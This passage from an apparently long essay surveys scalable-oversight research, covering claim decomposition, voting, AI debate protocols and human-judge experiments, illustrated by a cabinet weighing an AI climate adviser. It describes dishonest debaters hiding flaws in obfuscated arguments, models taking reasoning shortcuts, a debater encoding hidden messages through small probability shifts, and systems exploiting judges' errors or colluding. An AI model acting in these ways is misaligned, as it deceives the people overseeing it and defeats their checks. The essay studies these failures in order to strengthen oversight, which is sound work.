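| Three judges vote on each piece, and all 30 must pass | 80% | 0.6% | 0.80 |

The strict rule rejects nearly all bad advice, but also most good advice. Requiring only 27 passes makes the cabinet less responsive, because it can now accept a recommendation despite a failed piece, even when that piece is false and makes the whole recommendation bad. Taking a majority vote of three judges works much better, because the vote is wrong only if at least two of them make the same mistake.

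*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) carries this much further. Its AI agents solved a puzzle that requires moving 20 disks between pegs, making more than a million moves without an error. As *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) explains, the method splits the puzzle into single moves and takes a vote on each until one answer is far enough ahead. Voting works here because every move has a definite right answer and separate attempts rarely go wrong in the same way. Votes on the monsoon would be less useful, because thirty ministers who know nothing about tropical rainfall will probably share misconceptions, and the majority will then be wrong.

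### Stable decomposition

Voting makes the answers to the sub-claims more reliable. A cabinet can also look for an argument that depends less on any one of them. A decomposition is stable if its overall answer does not change when a few sub-claims are answered wrongly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition. Suppose each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The decomposition is ρ-stable if the overall answer then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors coincide. A revision dated July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition.

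Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 20 of 30 studies do. At least five of those 20 would have to be flawed for the drug to lose its majority. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the worst case is that flaws always come in groups of five. The chance of losing the majority is then 20 per cent, four times the chance that a single study is flawed, so ρ is 4. If the flaws were independent, the chance of losing the majority would be below 1 per cent.

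When all 30 pieces must be true, ρ is 30. The bound is then 150 per cent, which guarantees nothing, because the errors could be spread so that at least one piece is always wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many inexact judgements. Their method rejects such arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot separate them from the false ones, so a government that followed it would turn down some good programmes.

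### What a split can hide

Splitting a claim can expose a false statement among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a gene variant increases production of one protein, alters another and so causes certain nerve cells to degenerate. An AI checker accepted the claim as a whole, but when it judged the three parts separately, it accepted the first two and correctly rejected the third.

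The checker could reject the third part only because it was on the list. An adviser could give the cabinet 30 true claims about aircraft, costs and cooling and leave out the monsoon. The judges would answer every question correctly, and the cabinet would approve the programme. *CREDENCE* splits a sentence that already contains all its parts, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise asks experts whether a list of sub-claims covers the original sentence. "The aerosol programme is the best of the three" does not state the claims it depends on, so only someone who knows the subject can see what is missing from a list of them. The cabinet could invite farmers, engineers and foreign governments to add questions, since asking about the monsoon takes less knowledge than forecasting it.

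The adviser usually also decides how to split the claim. An adviser who says the monsoon will hold for fifty years could split that into fifty claims, one for each year. If the monsoon has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, each claim is 98 per cent likely to be true and a reasonable judge would accept every one, but the chance that all fifty are true is only 36 per cent. An adviser could also spread a flaw across so many parts that nobody could locate it, as in the obfuscated arguments that are a problem for debate. As a precaution, a person can ask for two different splits, such as by year and by region. If they lead to different conclusions, at least one contains a mistake, but agreement is weak evidence that the claim is right if the same adviser made both.

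Some judgements also depend on seeing the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how much evidence one experiment provides about whether an AI system is secretly scheming. Experts may disagree about that even when they consider it as a small, separate question. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often that is true of difficult research. Simplifying the climate model changes the ranking, which gives reason for doubt.

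The evidence may also not correspond to the individual parts of a recommendation. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that splitting a claim improves fact-checking considerably when each sub-claim comes with its own evidence and the verdicts on the sub-claims are reliable. Otherwise splitting helps less and can make fact-checking worse. Several thousand pages of analysis attached to the recommendation as a whole would not give each part its own evidence.

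For problems that do not split well, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the work by expertise instead. No expert can confirm the full answer, but each may be able to rule out some answers using knowledge of their own field. An agronomist could reject a programme that requires crops to grow in conditions they cannot survive, without judging its other effects.

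### Correct steps that miss the point

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI models reach correct answers to hard science questions. In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81 per cent metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the percentage fitted and stopped. The calculation was right, but the model never worked out the percentages for the other possible salts, so it had not ruled them out.

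Ren and colleagues call it "solution hacking" when a correct answer skips the reasoning a question is meant to test. Across eleven models, a panel of AI judges found such shortcuts in 8.2 to 44.1 per cent of correct answers. The panel agreed with human experts about 75 per cent of the time and missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts the experts found, so the true shares may be higher.

They then tested a checker that looked for mistakes in individual steps, using 109 solutions with shortcuts and 117 without. The checker passed 14.7 per cent of the shortcut solutions and 47 per cent of the honest ones, flagging the other 53.0 per cent of the honest ones for local slips. Its responsiveness was therefore about 0.32 if the aim is to approve only honest reasoning. The paper gives the checker's precision, the share of flagged solutions that contained shortcuts, as about 42 per cent. The paper's own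 counts imply about 60 per cent, and it does not explain the difference. Flagging every solution would give a precision of 48 per cent.

Some of these shortcuts would not matter to a principal who wants only the answer. One model found six consecutive primes with a given product by trying numbers near the sixth root, and anyone can multiply the primes to check the result. The thallium case is closer to the climate decision, because a climate model that is wrong about the monsoon might also reproduce the cooling after Mount Pinatubo's eruption. The cabinet should therefore add a sub-claim that the adviser has looked for rival climate models that fit the same record and ruled them out.

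### When an AI system does the splitting

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested assisted decomposition on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and others whether a model was being deceptive. The study used 416 raters and took the most common answer among three raters as the group's verdict. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each task into subtasks and suggested answers where it was confident, and the raters could edit those answers and fill in the rest.

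The raters' overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent without help and 64.5 per cent with it. On questions that Gemini got right by itself, they were 11.5 percentage points more accurate with help. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with help, meaning they corrected fewer of its mistakes.

Gemini left the raters little to work out for themselves. In the dataset on cultural knowledge, it supplied answers to 96 per cent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it left none blank. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove the assistance caused the changes. Because Gemini both split the questions and suggested the answers, the study also cannot isolate the effect of splitting. Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the model's verdict or, as in the meal-planning experiment, asking people for their own judgement first.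 The cabinet could have its accountants estimate the price of the aircraft before they see the adviser's figure.

### The climate recommendation as a tree

A small tree for the claim that the aerosol programme is the best of the three might look like this:

1. The programme would cool the planet at the stated cost.
   - The aircraft can deliver the particles at the stated price. This is a fact that test flights and contracts can largely settle.
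   - The particles would cool the planet as forecast. This is a fact that past eruptions can partly settle.
2. The harms are acceptable.
   - The monsoon would hold for fifty years. Nobody can answer this before the decision.
   - The lives saved outweigh the farms lost. This is a matter of value.
3. A later government could end the programme safely.
   - Carbon dioxide would fall far enough to let it phase out the flights within ten years. Nobody can answer this, though the current government can make it more likely.
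   - The remaining risk is fair to later generations. This is a matter of value.
4. The other two programmes would do worse.
   - The forecasts for those programmes are right. Nobody can answer this in full.
   - The cabinet's weights, applied to the three forecasts, put the aerosol programme first. This is a fact that accountants can check.

The tree is unstable because all four branches must hold. Three of its eight pieces are questions nobody can answer, even with more judges or more splitting. The ministers can decide the two matters of value, and their staff can do useful work on the three factual pieces.

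The cabinet could ask for a recommendation that would still be sound if the forecast about the monsoon were wrong. On the earlier scores, the adaptation programme gets 60 whatever happens, and the full aerosol programme gets 100 if the monsoon holds and 20 if it fails. A small aerosol programme that ended after twenty years might score 75 if the monsoon held and 62 if it failed. It would beat the adaptation programme either way, so the cabinet could choose between those two without settling the monsoon question. If the monsoon held, the small programme would score 25 points less than the full one. The scores would still come from the adviser, but it would need to be only roughly right about the monsoon's chances and more exact about how much damage a small programme could do.

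Of the four tests of real authority, decomposition helps most with responsiveness, because it makes the cabinet more likely to refuse a recommendation with an error in a checkable piece. It helps somewhat with options outside the menu, since ministers who can see which piece troubles them can ask for a programme that changes it. With the third branch, the cabinet faces the question of reversal before the first flight, though the programme is no easier to end. Decomposition does not lower the cost of refusal.

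## Debate between AI systems: the rules and what is proved about them

A full tree of sub-claims takes a lot of work to check, and the adviser that writes it can leave out the branch that matters. In debate, a second AI system attacks the recommendation, so the judge has to examine only the points on which the two systems disagree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

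### The debate game

The game has four steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

One system's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after each statement. The exchange ends when one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

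The debaters follow a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments, rather than listing everything relevant about beaches, prices and weather. Each tries to steer the argument towards the other's weakest point. A debater that answers Alaska and switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because the switch concedes that Alaska was wrong.

The method depends on the hypothesis that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A lie has to fit all the facts around it, so an opponent can refute it by pointing to one that it contradicts. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a game in which two players could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. Each player could reveal one pixel. If the honest player said that a spot was the cat's green eye, a player who claimed to see a dog had to call it a blade of grass. The honest player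 could then ask why there was no more green just above or below it.

A debater loses if its case has a single flaw, even if it has made several other good points. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a debater loses marks for ignoring an opponent's argument. When a conclusion combines many pieces of weak evidence, each debater states how confident it is in each piece, and its opponent can challenge that confidence only for being too high.

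Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training. Two copies of one model learn by playing against each other, as chess programs do, and people judge enough of the debates to supply the reward. After training, the system can state its answer without debating. A cabinet that bought such a system would receive a recommendation from a model trained on debates about other questions, judged by people the ministers don't know. To see the case against the recommendation, ministers would have to ask for a debate.

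Training may also fail to reach the honest play described in the theory. The paper sketches a cycle in which both copies learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again.

### What a weak judge could supervise in theory

To estimate how much debate could help a judge, Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a simple, fast computer program. Alone, the program can answer only questions it can compute quickly. If an AI system gives it an argument to check, it can also settle the problems in NP, such as finding the factors of 8,051. If two AI systems argue over many rounds and both play perfectly, the program can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger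 than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in the board game Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The game of Go also shows why this is plausible. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but if two professionals play on to the end, the amateur can count the score and see who won.

For example, suppose one debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points out a wrong one. The first debater then has to split that half in two and give a count for each part, and the process repeats. After 20 splits, the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and tested one number out of a million.

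The same method works for a simulation. An adviser could state what the climate would be after twenty-five years and after fifty, and its opponent could say which half of the forecast contained an error. They would repeat this for that half, and so on, until they disagreed about a single step of the calculation.

This works only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise, the adviser could choose random outcomes that suit its case. For example, it could make rainfall above average in each of the fifty years. One wet year is unremarkable, but fifty in a row would happen by chance about once in a million billion tries. An opponent could sometimes expose this by pointing to a total that should have averaged out, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a total always exists.

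### The last disputed point

The judge must be able to settle the last point correctly, and reaching such a point can take many steps. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater names the first lemma it says is wrong, and the other defends it. They continue until they disagree about a single logical inference. A judge with some basic training might be able to check that inference without understanding all its terms, but Irving and colleagues present this as an open question about people that only experiments can answer.

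Judges also tend to reject premises they dislike, even when both debaters accept them. The paper suggests having several judges vote, giving more weight to people who judge well, or at least finding out which questions people judge badly.

Some questions have no answer that anyone can defend. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it can also show that ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could avoid every hard question by claiming ignorance. They also suggest a simple test of whether debates are working: asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the last few statements still swing the judge from one side to the other, the debate has not settled anything. A cabinet that held its own debate could ask its ministers for their opinions in the same way.

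### Errors that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, the opponent always knew which half was wrong, but an opponent may not know this in other debates. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

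A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Nobody has announced its factors, but a quick test proves that it has some. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim in two: there is no prime factor below some number X, and there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false but cannot say which, because a system that could always tell would also be able to find the factors by trying about a thousand values of X, halving the range each time. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong but that it doesn't know which.

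Barnes and Christiano do not think that this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking its proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in its proof is stronger evidence than failing to find one in the opposing argument. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, for every physics question they had studied, they could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one.

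A debater can use a general recipe to defend an answer, even a wrong one. It picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. It argues that the sub-claim implies the answer, then supports the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, it has either arrived at a claim that happens to be true or collected enough false claims to support almost anything. The debater doesn't know which of its claims are false, so its opponent cannot get it to reveal them.

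A judge who checks only part of a long argument sees much the same thing whether or not it contains a flaw. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 98 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. When one debater says that the risk of a hidden flaw is small and the other says that it is large, the judge has no way to choose between them.

An honest debater can't always avoid this by giving a short, clear argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often rightly 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. The climate adviser's forecast may likewise depend on patterns it learned from data. An argument written for ministers would then have a different structure from the adviser's own reasons, and even an honest adviser might be unable to find a mistake in the argument.

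### Writing the whole argument out

One repair is to require a complete argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the proponent, the AI system that defends a claim, writes out every step in a form that a person could judge. The opponent, which attacks the claim, points to one step, and the judge rules on that step alone.

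"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument becomes. The honest system needs only slightly more computing power than it takes to produce the argument, even if the other system has unlimited computing power. A dishonest system cannot hide a bad step in a long argument, because both systems can predict how a person would judge each step, so its opponent can go through the whole argument and find the bad one.

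*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for the New York state legislature. He placed a few key phrases in them that gave him enormous power. The legislators had formal authority over him but passed the laws without knowing what they were approving. A second drafter as skilled as Moses could have pointed to the phrases, and the legislators could probably have judged them once they knew where to look.

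The protocol also allows for disagreement among people. In one example, the proponent reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students to learn, and excludes a study because of a flaw in its method. It must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75 per cent. If the opponent objects, several people examine the study, and the proponent wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent. When the next step depends on chance, each side supplies a random number and the two together determine the outcome, so an adviser could not choose fifty wet years for itself. This version needs more human judgements the more sensitive the final answer is to small errors in the stated probabilities.

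People judge these debates only during training. Afterwards, the two systems still debate, and users trust the proponent's answer unless the opponent objects. For a cabinet, the opponent would take the place of the expert who might have spoken up, and the arrangement would depend on its willingness to object.

The proof applies only to arguments that a person could have checked by reading them in full, and someone has to write them in full. Suppose the adviser's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. The complete argument then has a million steps. The adviser could instead write out its own 1,000 steps and explain only the one that the opponent challenges, for a total of 2,000. This saves no work if neither system can identify which of the adviser's steps is false, because the opponent then has to check them all.

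### Making the proponent find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, shifts the burden of finding a flaw in the argument from the opponent to the proponent. The proponent still splits its claim into sub-claims, but the opponent only has to estimate the probability that each one is true. The proponent must then choose a sub-claim, say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and defend that answer in the next round. If neither side can locate the flaw, the opponent wins.

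Suppose that a false claim depends on 1,000 steps, that one of them is false, and that neither system knows which. The opponent gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. Together, these small doubts are enough to reject the claim. To win, the proponent has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but as far as it can tell, they are all correct.

An honest proponent with 1,000 true steps could face the same estimates. It would have to convince the judge that a particular estimate of 99.9% should have been 100%, and human judgement is not that precise. The protocol therefore accepts a true claim only if the proponent can find a stable decomposition, meaning one whose overall answer stays the same despite a few mistakes.

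Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest proponent with a stable decomposition can always win, and that an honest opponent can beat a dishonest proponent, even one that uses an obfuscated argument, with about as much computing power as the proponent. But the second guarantee holds on average over many questions. A system trained this way could still be wrong about a few of them, possibly including the only question of this kind that the cabinet has to ask.

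### Checking a sample

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proponent splits its claim into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. If the opponent can show that just a few wrong marks would make the claim fail, the proponent loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that one. At the last level, a person rules on the remaining sub-claim.

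The paper's example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proponent says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the proponent is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of picking a paper that doesn't support the claim. With eleven random picks, the opponent would find at least one such paper about 96 per cent of the time.

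Now suppose the proponent says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single wrong mark would overturn this majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, the opponent can instead reject the argument as too sensitive.

The protocol's designers must set a limit on sensitivity, called ρ, in advance. A limit of 4 admits arguments in which a randomly picked sub-claim has at least a one in four chance of being a lie. The table shows the smallest whole-number limit that admits each of several arguments, and how much work a debate then takes if it goes three levels deep and each sub-claim depends on 99 more.

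| Papers claimed to support the point, out of 99 | Wrong marks needed to hide a false claim | Chance that one pick finds a wrong mark | Limit (ρ) | Cost over three levels (ρ³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, with a majority needed | 26 | 35% | 3 | 27 |
| 66, with a majority needed | 17 | 26% | 4 | 64 |
| 60, with a majority needed | 11 | 18% | 6 | 216 |
| 50, with a majority needed | 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |
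| 99, with all of them needed | 1 | 1% | 99 | 970,299 |

The last figure is also the size of the full tree, because 99 × 99 × 99 is 970,299. With a limit of 4, the opponent has at least a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim at each of the three levels, so a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 runs would catch it 95 per cent of the time, and the judge answers one question per run.

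These guarantees hold for each individual question. An honest player also does best by being honest, whatever the other player does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate. Both features suit a government that makes a decision only once.

The opponent in this protocol has to understand how the argument fits together well enough to calculate the odds for its random pick, but it doesn't have to know which sub-claims are false. So in principle the cabinet's own staff could play the opponent with a random number generator, without trusting a second AI system. However, Li and colleagues assume that people can easily confirm that the sub-claims together settle the claim. This assumption matters because a random pick can't find a claim that the adviser left off the list.

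Li and colleagues also prove a minimum number of questions for every protocol of this kind in which asking questions is the only way to learn about human judgement. If the argument has a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, the opponent and the judge together must ask at least 58 questions to reach the right verdict 95 per cent of the time, even if the opponent is honest and can see the whole tree. With a sensitivity of 50, they must ask at least 112,500.

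The new protocol is therefore close to the best possible, so better rules would not make a delicate argument easy to check. Li and colleagues note that computer science has much stronger methods for cases where the checker can read the program it relies on, but nobody can read the program behind human judgement. If the adviser's case requires thousands of uncertain steps to be right, ministers could still refuse to consider it until the adviser finds an argument with more room for error.

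### How little the judge has to read

In theory, human time is the smallest of the resources that debate requires. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated that a judge must read around 20 bits (0s or 1s) of a debate about a question whose input is a million bits long, even if the question is extremely hard to solve.

The method resembles doubly-efficient debate. The proponent writes out a long calculation, the opponent gives the position of a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Writing down a position in a list of a million takes 20 bits, and checking the step takes about three more. The judge cannot do much better, because a verdict based on only 10 bits could depend on at most 1,024 positions in the input.

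The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the bad step, which real systems cannot always do. Li and colleagues note that in the example with 99 papers and three levels, doubly-efficient debate would need just one human judgement. But the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 pieces to find the right one to ask about. The time a cabinet would need to judge a debate is therefore a minor worry compared with whether the opponent can find the error and whether the judge will recognise it.

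### What the proofs assume about the judge

All of these proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, which in computer science is a source that answers any question in a single step. The oracle's answers at the bottom of the tree are correct by definition, so the proofs show that debate reaches the verdict people would reach if they judged every piece themselves. If people would all make the same mistake about a piece, debate returns that mistake, and the "honest" debater in the proof is the one that predicts it.

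This assumption suits questions of value. When ministers decide how many farms it is worth losing to save one life, no further fact could show that their answer was false, so it is reasonable to treat the judge's answer as final. It doesn't suit predictions about the monsoon, because whether the monsoon fails doesn't depend on what ministers believe.

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow the oracle's answers to vary at random, as people's answers do. They leave open whether the proofs could still hold with a judge that is simply wrong about some questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an extended model in which the human judge may answer "I don't know" to questions that an AI system can answer. This model is closer to the position of a cabinet, but obfuscated arguments become a problem again in it.

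Even random mistakes by the judge can make it much harder for the sampling protocol to detect a false claim. Suppose that the judge rules wrongly 5 per cent of the time. Over three levels with a limit of 4, a proponent with a sound argument loses 5 per cent of the runs. A proponent that defends a false claim, and hides its errors as well as the rules allow, loses about 6.4 per cent. With a perfect judge, about 190 runs would be enough to catch the false claim. With this judge it takes roughly 3,000, and the cabinet would have to know the judge's error rate precisely.

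Taking a vote among several judges would reduce wrong verdicts if the judges' mistakes were independent. It would help much less against a proponent that has learned which questions people get wrong and builds its argument so that the false sub-claims are answers to those questions. The proofs also assume that the two systems compete and do not collude against the judge.

### What an honest winner can still choose

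A debater can win honestly and still influence the judge in ways that the rules don't cover. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater correctly argues that it is. It could prove this with several pieces of true evidence, and it chooses the ones that also suggest the owner neglected the maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge but also forms a view of the owner that nobody tested.

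Holland and colleagues prove something narrower than this. In the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for chance, the proponent states a probability at each step, and the judge tolerates small errors. A proponent can shift every probability slightly up or slightly down to signal one of two hidden messages and still win almost as often. An upward shift of 0.04 percentage points is undetectable in any one step. But over 25 million steps with even odds, it would produce about 10,000 extra "yes" outcomes, four times the standard deviation, and anyone who looked at the whole record could read the message.

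One proposed partial remedy is to let the opponent object to a small bias that persists over many steps, though the judge then has to do more work to confirm it. This would catch that bias, but not a debater that makes a biased choice among true arguments. In the climate example, an adviser could win an honest debate about the price of the aircraft by comparing them with the most wasteful sea walls ever built, and ministers might later think worse of the adaptation programme even though it was never debated.

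The cabinet's wording of the question also limits what a debate can reveal. In the original game, debaters choose their own answers, so the second debater in the holiday example can name any destination in the world. Likewise, if the cabinet asked which climate programme it should adopt, a second system could propose the small aerosol programme that ends after twenty years, and would win if it could show that ministers would prefer it. But if the cabinet asked which of the three programmes was best, the system could not give that answer, because the small programme is not one of the three.

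The later protocols judge yes-or-no claims, so they settle only what somebody has already proposed. Debate could establish beyond doubt that the aerosol programme is the best of three poor options, but whoever drew up the list would still have the power that a proposer has over someone who can only accept or veto. Ministers could weaken that power by asking open questions and by letting the opponent win with an option that the adviser did not offer.

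### Debating the monsoon

The monsoon forecast is the part of the climate recommendation that the cabinet is least able to check by itself. Suppose ministers judge a debate about it. The adviser says the monsoon will hold for fifty years. The opponent says the adviser's model misjudges how land and sea respond to dimmer sunlight. The adviser replies that the model reproduces the rainfall recorded after Mount Pinatubo's eruption at 66 of 99 weather stations.

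If the opponent disputes the match, the debate can end in a question that ministers can settle. Their staff pick 11 of the 66 stations at random and compare the published rainfall with the model's figures, using a margin of error fixed beforehand. If the model really matched fewer than 50 stations, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding a false claim. They don't need to understand climate modelling or rely on the adviser's word, because the rainfall records existed before the adviser did.

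A competent opponent would probably attack a different point. It could accept the match and object that one brief eruption proves little about decades of dimmer sunlight, which any minister can follow. The adviser might answer with simulations of longer dimming, but those come from the model in dispute, and the next rounds would be about the model's equations for clouds and sea temperatures. The debate would end at a physical question that neither ministers nor any human expert can answer. A judge who ruled on it anyway would be guessing, and in the proofs that guess would count as the truth.

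The rule about admitting ignorance gives ministers a better way to end the debate. The opponent could argue that nobody can know from the available evidence how the monsoon would respond, and the adviser would then have to produce an argument that ended in a claim ministers could check. If it could not, ministers would learn that they had no independent support for its estimate of a 95 per cent chance. They would have to apply the rule carefully, since an opponent biased against the aerosol programme could call every long-range forecast unknowable, including those for the other two programmes.

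What ministers should do next depends on how bad a failed monsoon would be. If the aerosol programme needs only an even chance of the monsoon holding to be better than the adaptation programme, some ministers might accept, on the adviser's record, that the chance is at least that high. If it needs a 90 per cent chance, the cabinet would have good reason to vote no, because it has just watched the adviser fail to defend its estimate.

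## Experiments with debate and weaker judges

The proofs about debate treat the judge's answers as correct. Real judges may know little about a subject and hold mistaken beliefs about it, and experiments can measure how often they side with the debater who is right. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. A cabinet with one adviser is in much the same position as that judge.

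The early results were mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same with AI debaters in 2024. People without expertise reached up to 88 per cent accuracy in Khan's study, according to Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take these results to suggest that some of the gains came from debaters finding evidence for the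 judge, and not from better checking. That kind of help could be useful to ministers if a revealing passage lay somewhere in the adviser's thousands of pages, but not if they already had the passage in front of them and could not tell whether it was true.

### People as judges

Rahman and colleagues chose a subject that people already had strong views about. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Each person gave a first answer, questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants. The consultant argued for a side picked at random, so it was right about half the time.

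People were right in 63.2 per cent of 448 sessions before debate and 70.1 per cent after it. In another 448 sessions, which used consultancy, their accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs far more than consultancy did (71.1 against 55.9 per cent). Among sceptics the figures were 69.0 and 64.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paper's counts also show how people respond to a single adviser. People ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and about 63 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Their responsiveness, the difference between these rates, was therefore about 0.21, on a subject that everyone had lived through. They were also overconfident. Their confidence after consultancy had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 from always saying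 50 per cent. After debate the score was 0.231.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The main result comes from 92 of the study's 507 human participants, who were spread over five experiments. These 92 chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, and chance alone would produce a change at least this large in about 3 per cent of such experiments. Another 80 people questioned a consultant instead, and their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

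In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Confidence nevertheless rose more in the consultancy group, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68.

The debate group's gain looks less impressive when compared with random guessing. The group started below 50 per cent, partly because the study balanced people who held a true general belief about the topic against people who held a false one, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. It finished with 53 right answers out of 92, and guessing would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. The gap between the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups is also too small to rule out chance. However, people in two of the other experiments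 also read a debate and answered before they discussed it with anyone. Adding their answers gives 190 right out of 324, or 58.6 per cent, and guessing would do at least that well only about one time in a thousand. Debate probably did leave people slightly more accurate than chance. Those who began with a false general belief were still right only 44.4 per cent of the time after the main debates.

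Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helps people answer related questions. Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the question before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the one after it. The paper describes this as a transferable benefit, mainly because 58.4 per cent is close to the 57.6 per cent in the main experiment. But the result was not significant, and its margin of error runs from 49 to 67 per cent, so the participants may have been guessing.

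The best human accuracy, 65.3 per cent, came from combining answers. Carro and colleagues put the existing answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. A simple majority vote was right 62.5 per cent of the time, close to the 62.8 per cent expected if each person is right 58.6 per cent of the time and errs independently.

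Group discussion did not help in the same way. In an experiment where people discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Ministers judging a debate might do well to write down their votes before discussing it.

### AI systems as judges

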